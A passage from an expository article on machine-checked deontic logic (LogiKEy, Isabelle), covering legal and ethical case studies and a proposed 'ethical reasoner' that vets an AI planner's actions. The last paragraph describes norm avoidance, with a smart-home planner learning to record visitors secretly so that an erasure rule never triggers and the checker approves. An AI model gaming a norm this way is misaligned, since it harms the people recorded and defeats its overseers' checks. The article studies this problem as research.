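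Lawniczak then tried adding agents to the Carmo–Jones logic in two ways. Giving each agent its own obligation operator still handled contrary-to-duty cases, and Nitpick found models with up to two worlds. Using a single operator that takes the agent as a parameter is more flexible, because it allows rules for groups of agents. But contrary-to-duty cases caused problems, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. That is too few for a useful test, because an agent cannot fail in a one-world model, and an agent who cannot fail has no actual obligations in this logic.

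Statutes also leave courts to weigh competing values, which another LogiKEy case study models. Two computer scientists worked with the legal philosopher Bertram Lomfeld, whose theory arranges legal values around four poles: freedom, security, utility and equality. The theory treats a legal rule as a conditional preference. For example, if there is a pandemic and voluntary measures fail, health security outweighs freedom of movement. The group encoded the theory in a modal logic of preferences and applied it to well-known disputes over who owns a wild animal. One party typically appeals to the certainty of actual possession, and the other to the freedom to pursue an activity without interference. After the group also encoded the necessary legal and everyday knowledge, Isabelle could verify the predicted outcomes and identify the values that justified them. Since the preferences are part of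 the input, these results test whether the theory can reproduce a decision, not whether the court weighed the values correctly.

### Gewirth's argument for universal rights

In ethics, the most ambitious case study concerns Alan Gewirth's "Principle of Generic Consistency". Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally committed to the view that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. Its main steps are:

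1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them.
6. Every purposive agent therefore has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined the Carmo–Jones logic with David Kaplan's logic of demonstratives, which handles the word "I", and added quantifiers over individuals and over purposes. They defined a right to something as an ideal obligation that nobody interfere with it. They left "good", "needs" and "interferes with" undefined, so only the axioms limit what these terms can mean. According to the axioms, anyone who is a purposive agent is essentially one. Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, though having them and lacking them are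 both possible. Other axioms connect goodness with action and with obligation.

The disputed move is from step 4, about what is good for me, to step 5, about what others owe me. In Isabelle it has four parts:

- I ought to have freedom and well-being, given that they are necessary goods for me.
- The condition is fulfilled, so this becomes an ideal obligation.
- Ideally, then, it must be possible for me to have them.
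- By an axiom about interference, it is then ideally obligatory that nobody interfere with them.

The second part uses a theorem of the Carmo–Jones logic that a conditional obligation becomes an ideal one if its condition is settled and its fulfilment is possible but not certain. The encoding therefore needs the axiom that people can have or lack freedom and well-being. Because the theorem transfers a duty to a narrower context, it depends on condition (e), from which Kjos-Hanssen derived absurd results. Gewirth's conclusion may well still follow in a repaired logic, but someone would have to check the proof again.

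Isabelle verified the whole derivation. Benzmüller and colleagues say the provers also helped find and fix some issues in Gewirth's argument, which they describe only as minor. They present the result as evidence that computers can handle a demanding ethical theory without trivializing it, and the detail of the encoding supports this claim.

A verified proof of Gewirth's conclusion doesn't establish that the conclusion is true, because a critic can still dispute the axioms. Someone who doubts that my needs create duties for others won't accept that claim as an axiom. The proof still narrows the dispute, because a critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject a particular axiom, a definition or the logic. A critic can also delete an axiom and see whether the proof still works. But a single successful derivation is a weak test of a theory, since someone encoding the theory can keep adding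 axioms until the conclusion follows. Holding the ethical premises fixed and varying one disputed assumption is more informative.

### The repugnant conclusion

Parent and Benzmüller's 2024 study takes this approach to a problem from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parent and Benzmüller encoded a smaller version, the mere addition paradox, which produces the conclusion when repeated. In population A, everyone has an excellent life. A+ contains the same number of equally happy people, plus some others whose lives are less good but worth living. B is as large as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average of A+ but below that of A. Three judgements seem plausible:

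- A is better than B. Otherwise, repeating the step would lead to the repugnant conclusion.
- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is better than A+, because its average is higher and its distribution more equal.

If betterness is transitive, the second and third judgements make B at least as good as A, which contradicts the first. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have proposed giving up transitivity. To test this, Parent and Benzmüller expressed the comparisons in system E. "X is at least as good as Y" means that X is permitted given X or Y, and "X is better than Y" adds that Y is forbidden given X or Y. Sledgehammer proved that the three judgements are inconsistent if the ranking of worlds is transitive. When they dropped that assumption, Nitpick found a three-world model.

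They then tried weaker conditions on the ranking. Quasi-transitivity requires only "strictly better than" to be transitive, and acyclicity only forbids cycles in which each world is strictly better than the next. An interval order compares all worlds but allows differences too small to matter, so a may be as good as b, and b as good as c, without a being as good as c. The results also depend on how one evaluates conditional obligations. Besides the two definitions of "best" introduced with system E, the table covers David Lewis's rule, which doesn't refer to best worlds. Under that rule, p is obligatory given q if q is impossible, or if there is a world with both p and q such that no q-world without p is at least as good.

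| Condition on the ranking | At least as good as all others | No other world strictly better | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Acyclicity | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | Consistent | Inconsistent in finite models | Consistent |
| Interval order | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Transitivity | Inconsistent | Inconsistent in finite models | Inconsistent |
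| Transitivity, with all worlds comparable | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Sledgehammer proved the inconsistency for models with up to seven worlds but timed out on larger ones. Parent and Benzmüller proved by hand that the judgements are inconsistent in every finite model, and that any model satisfying them must contain an endless series of ever better B-worlds. They do not recommend using such models to avoid the inconsistency, because without a best world this definition can make everything obligatory.

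They prefer to weaken transitivity, which they consider less extreme than abandoning it. Acyclicity restores consistency under every rule, but the result for quasi-transitivity is less secure because it depends on letting one population correspond to several worlds. Nitpick's model has four worlds for three populations. One way to build such a model is to make A true in two worlds, one exactly as good as the B-world and one that cannot be compared with it.

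Yet Parfit's comparison assumes that other things are equal, which suggests one world for each population. A is then strictly better than B, and B strictly better than A+, so quasi-transitivity makes A strictly better than A+. That contradicts the second judgement, whichever rule one uses. Acyclicity still avoids the contradiction, but anyone who adopts this solution has to accept that A and A+ are equally good, even though A is better than B and B is better than A+.

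## The proposal to govern AI systems with encoded norms

In the case studies so far, researchers typed in questions and could wait for the answers. Benzmüller and colleagues want the same tools to work inside a machine and check what it is about to do. In the architecture they set out in 2020, one component plans and another, the ethical reasoner, checks the plan:

1. An AI planner proposes an action. It can be a neural network, a symbolic program or a mixture, because the check does not depend on how the planner arrived at the proposal.
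2. The system holds the action back, at least if it is one of the most critical ones.
3. The ethical reasoner receives the proposal, pointers to relevant data, and the encoded laws or ethical theories.
4. It judges whether the action is acceptable and gives an explanation.
5. The system carries out the action only if it passes.

The proposal is attractive because people can read and debate the norms even if nobody understands the planner. Benzmüller and colleagues regard the check against these norms as an additional safeguard, and would also like the planner itself to have sound ethical judgement.

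One example is a smart home, which processes personal data around the clock and therefore has to comply with the GDPR. Given a description of the situation, the home should check its own compliance and act on any breach. The design comes from earlier work by Liao and colleagues, and in it several stakeholders each have their own norms. When the norms conflict, an argumentation engine looks for an agreement and explains the decision. Such an engine is a program that works out which of several opposing arguments can stand. LogiKEy could not yet fully supply it in 2020, because work on embedding argumentation in higher-order logic (HOL) was still under way.

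Suppose the home has recorded a visitor unlawfully and the planner proposes to erase the recording. An ethical reasoner that uses the data-protection norms in system E and checks only unconditional duties can derive a duty to keep the data and so block the erasure that the law requires. The software around the logic must therefore put the right facts into the condition of each query.

### What exists at layer L3

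Benzmüller and colleagues divide the work at L3, the layer for applications, into four steps:

1. Choose an application, such as an autonomous car or a smart home, and define the objectives.
2. Choose and build an architecture for the component that will house the ethical reasoner.
3. Install the encoded theory from L2 and test it offline. It should answer sample queries correctly and in reasonable time, and be able to check a proposed action for compliance.
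4. Test, assess and demonstrate the system in practice.

They describe the last step in one sentence, but they divide L1 into eight steps and illustrate most of them with finished work. In 2020 they described deployment in cars, homes and social robots as future research. They also planned to give theories such as Gewirth's to simulated agents and study how the agents behave alone and in groups.

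Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, list several later applications in law, including models of how competing legal values justify a decision, of a "right to know" and of mental privacy. A researcher can query these formalisations, but they do not control a running machine. Benzmüller et al. also describe L3 more broadly, as the layer for modelling and assessing concrete scenarios. A classroom puzzle about two children who may or may not be liars counts as L3 in this sense.

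The method has been used in teaching, though this is a different purpose from governing machines. Two of the three authors taught a course at the University of Bamberg in three successive winters, to small groups of computer science and philosophy students. The students began with the puzzle, then encoded Chisholm's four sentences in several ways, and finished with Gödel's argument. The computer scientists were usually quicker with Isabelle, and the philosophers were quicker to see why the problems mattered. More than once, a student's question exposed a mistake in an unfinished research theory. Benzmüller and colleagues present these observations as impressions, not as findings of a controlled study.

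They noticed that students struggled to understand proofs that Sledgehammer had found. This difficulty also matters for the ethical reasoner, because the architecture is supposed to give an explanation with each verdict, and most homeowners would find such a proof harder to understand than a logic student does. The LogiKEy group has written a visualiser that draws the worlds and their ranking in Nitpick's models as a labelled graph. Parent has also worked on the problem, and dblp's *17th DEON 2025* (2025) lists a paper on explanations in Åqvist's systems that he wrote with Agata Ciabattoni and Blaž Istenič Urh.

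### Speed

A machine that waits for permission needs the answer in time, but HOL is undecidable, so a prover may never return one. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that simple problems stay decidable after translation. This holds for formulas such as ∀w. ∀v. (R w v → (p v ∧ q v)), which comes from the encoding of standard deontic logic (SDL). The condition R w v, called a guard, restricts the quantifiers to pairs of worlds that R relates, and a decision procedure exists for formulas whose quantifiers all have guards. Propositional system E is also decidable.

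This helps less with statutes, whose rules apply to every company or every item of data. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning becomes much harder once a deontic logic has quantifiers. Even a decidable problem can take too long to solve.

They also reply empirically, concluding from the case studies that undecidability "often does not hinder efficient experimentation". But an experimenter can wait, or rephrase a query that gets no answer. When the researchers looked for a contradiction in the system E version of the data-protection case, the provers reached the twenty-second limit without an answer, which left open whether the norms were consistent. The norms are known to be consistent only because Nitpick found a model, and it could not have done so for the logics of agency that have only infinite models.

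If both tools fail, the machine needs a default. Blocking the action is reasonable when a smart home is about to share a recording, but not when a car needs to brake. Benzmüller and colleagues leave such details of the architecture open. They also could not compare their provers' speed with that of rival systems, because they knew of no other implementation of conditional deontic logics with quantifiers.

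HOL can sometimes make reasoning faster. In the teaching paper, Benzmüller and colleagues discuss an inference that the logician George Boolos constructed from five axioms, three of which describe an extremely fast-growing function. In the kind of first-order calculus that automatic provers use, the shortest proof is too long to write down in this universe. Once a person supplies a single higher-order definition, provers find a proof in milliseconds. The example is a good argument for using HOL during design, but HOL would help a running machine in this way only if someone had supplied the right definitions in advance.

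### From legal text to formula

Legislators often leave terms vague, sometimes deliberately, so that courts can interpret them in context, but anyone who encodes a law has to choose an interpretation before a case arises. Benzmüller and colleagues concede that LogiKEy does not remove this problem, but respond that a team of logicians, lawyers, ethicists and practitioners can try out several readings and use the provers to explore what each implies.

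Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had already worked this way on an argument for the existence of God by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. They tried interpretations of terms such as "necessary being" until they found a version that Isabelle could verify. If a reading of a philosophical argument makes the conclusion follow, that counts in the reading's favour. Lawyers have no such test for a statute, since a reading on which a company complies may be just as consistent as one on which it does not. The provers can help lawyers find cases that two readings decide differently, but not choose between the readings.

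Some terms apply by degree. Lawniczak suggests handling them with fuzzy logic, in which a sentence can be, say, 0.7 true, though someone would still have to decide on the number. The experiments on the AI Act did not include fuzzy logic.

The facts need interpretation too. In the data-protection file, the researchers entered as an axiom that the company had processed the data unlawfully. A smart home would have to determine for itself whether processing was unlawful, perhaps by working out whether a visitor had consented to a recording. In the proposed architecture, the planner and the ethical reasoner share the same application data. If the data wrongly show that the visitor consented, the planner may propose to keep the recording, and the ethical reasoner will approve it with a correct proof.

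According to Benzmüller and colleagues, language models can now produce usable first drafts of a formalisation from a description in ordinary language. In the course, Sledgehammer and Nitpick then test the draft, but students still have to judge whether the definitions and assumptions capture the intended meaning.

The three authors give no figures for how often the drafts are right. Such figures would matter because the provers cannot detect a draft that is consistent but narrower than the law, like Lawniczak's rule on social scoring. A person or another model has to compare the formula with the text to find that kind of mistake.

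### The choice of logic

Someone also has to choose the ethical reasoner's logic. Since there is no agreement on which deontic logic is best, Benzmüller and colleagues standardised the framework, HOL, and left the choice of logic to the user.

In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller and colleagues defend this policy against what they call "logical imperialism", the adoption of one logic as the unquestioned basis for large bodies of formal work. They worry most about assumptions that later users no longer notice. Some mathematical libraries, for example, stipulate that 1/0 = 0. This is convenient because (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z then holds even when z is 0. But users can then also prove that every division by zero gives the same number. Benzmüller and colleagues accept such conventions as long as users can see and revise them.

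LogiKEy interprets every logic in classical HOL, so one might object that it has a single foundation of its own. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that they chose HOL for practical reasons, mainly its expressiveness and mature provers, and that another sufficiently strong logic could replace it.

Their examples come from metaphysics and mathematics, and they grant that a single, well-understood foundation may be best for industrial verification. An ethical reasoner in a car is closer to industrial verification than to metaphysics. People who want to certify or challenge its verdicts need to know which logic it uses, because different logics can yield different conclusions from the same norms. For example, the Carmo–Jones logic and system E give different results when Chisholm's man stays at home but can still tell his neighbours that he is coming.

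Having several logics to choose from is therefore most useful during design, when developers can look for such disagreements. They have to settle on one before deployment. In LogiKEy, the choice depends on the quantifiers and modalities in the text. This rules out some logics but doesn't decide between system E and the Carmo–Jones logic, since both can express conditional obligations.

### Answer set programming and reinforcement learning

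At the 2025 DEON conference in Vienna, other researchers presented tools whose logic is fixed from the start. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions to answer set programming, in which the user writes rules and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that the rules support. People already use answer set programming to schedule trains and plan hospital work, so deolingo could add norms to existing software.

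One of their examples concerns a cottage:

- A fence is forbidden unless there is a permission for it.
- If there is a forbidden fence, it must be white.
- A fence is permitted if the cottage is by the sea.

For a cottage by the sea with a fence, deolingo derives that the fence is permitted and outputs the reason, "The cottage is by the sea", which the programmer wrote next to the rules. If the cottage is inland, the fence is forbidden, but there is also a duty to have a white fence. Since a white fence is a fence, this implies a duty to have a fence, which SDL cannot represent alongside the prohibition without contradiction. In deolingo, the duty and the prohibition are inconsistent only if the facts leave open whether there is a fence. Here there is one, so the owner has already violated the prohibition, and deolingo still derives the duty to have a white fence.

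Compared with LogiKEy, deolingo offers built-in exceptions and readable explanations. Its search is also easier to keep finite, because the solver replaces variables with particular objects before searching. However, its language is fixed and less expressive. *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre) designs the underlying logic around a normal form in which the deontic operators apply only to the simplest statements. Users of deolingo cannot directly enter an obligation about an obligation, but Cabalar and Moar say that users can enter an equivalent simpler formula. The tool does not yet handle time, but *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines its logic with a temporal one.

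Three of the twenty full papers at the conference were about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little let an agent infer its norms from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket. If the agent has seen only one action in a situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden. It then learns the task using only obligatory and permitted actions.

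The agent first had to find its way to the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant positions. It violated no norms and completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. On a full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt.

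This method needs no prover while the agent is acting, so it avoids the problem of speed. But Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligation" may just be the demonstrators' usual route to the baskets. The perfect record also depends on a simulation in which every action has a predictable result. If the agent ended up somewhere new by chance, it would have no norms to guide it. The researchers also still had to write norms down. The demonstrators were themselves trained agents, and they had learned to behave because the researchers programmed monitors for collisions, shoplifting and other violations.

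Larger environments pose another difficulty. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) observe that most methods for making agents sensitive to norms suit environments with a modest number of states. They adapt one such method to deep neural networks.

Learning agents can also obey a norm to the letter while defeating its purpose. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance and describes it as a frequent problem for existing methods of teaching norms to such agents. The problem would affect the architecture that van der Torre, one of the paper's co-authors, helped to propose in 2020. Suppose a smart home must erase a recording if the visitor objects, and its planner earns rewards for keeping recordings. The planner may learn to record people without telling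 them, so that nobody objects. An ethical reasoner with only the erasure norm would approve every step, because no step violates it. To prevent this, someone would have to notice the pattern and encode another norm, such as a duty to tell visitors about the recording.
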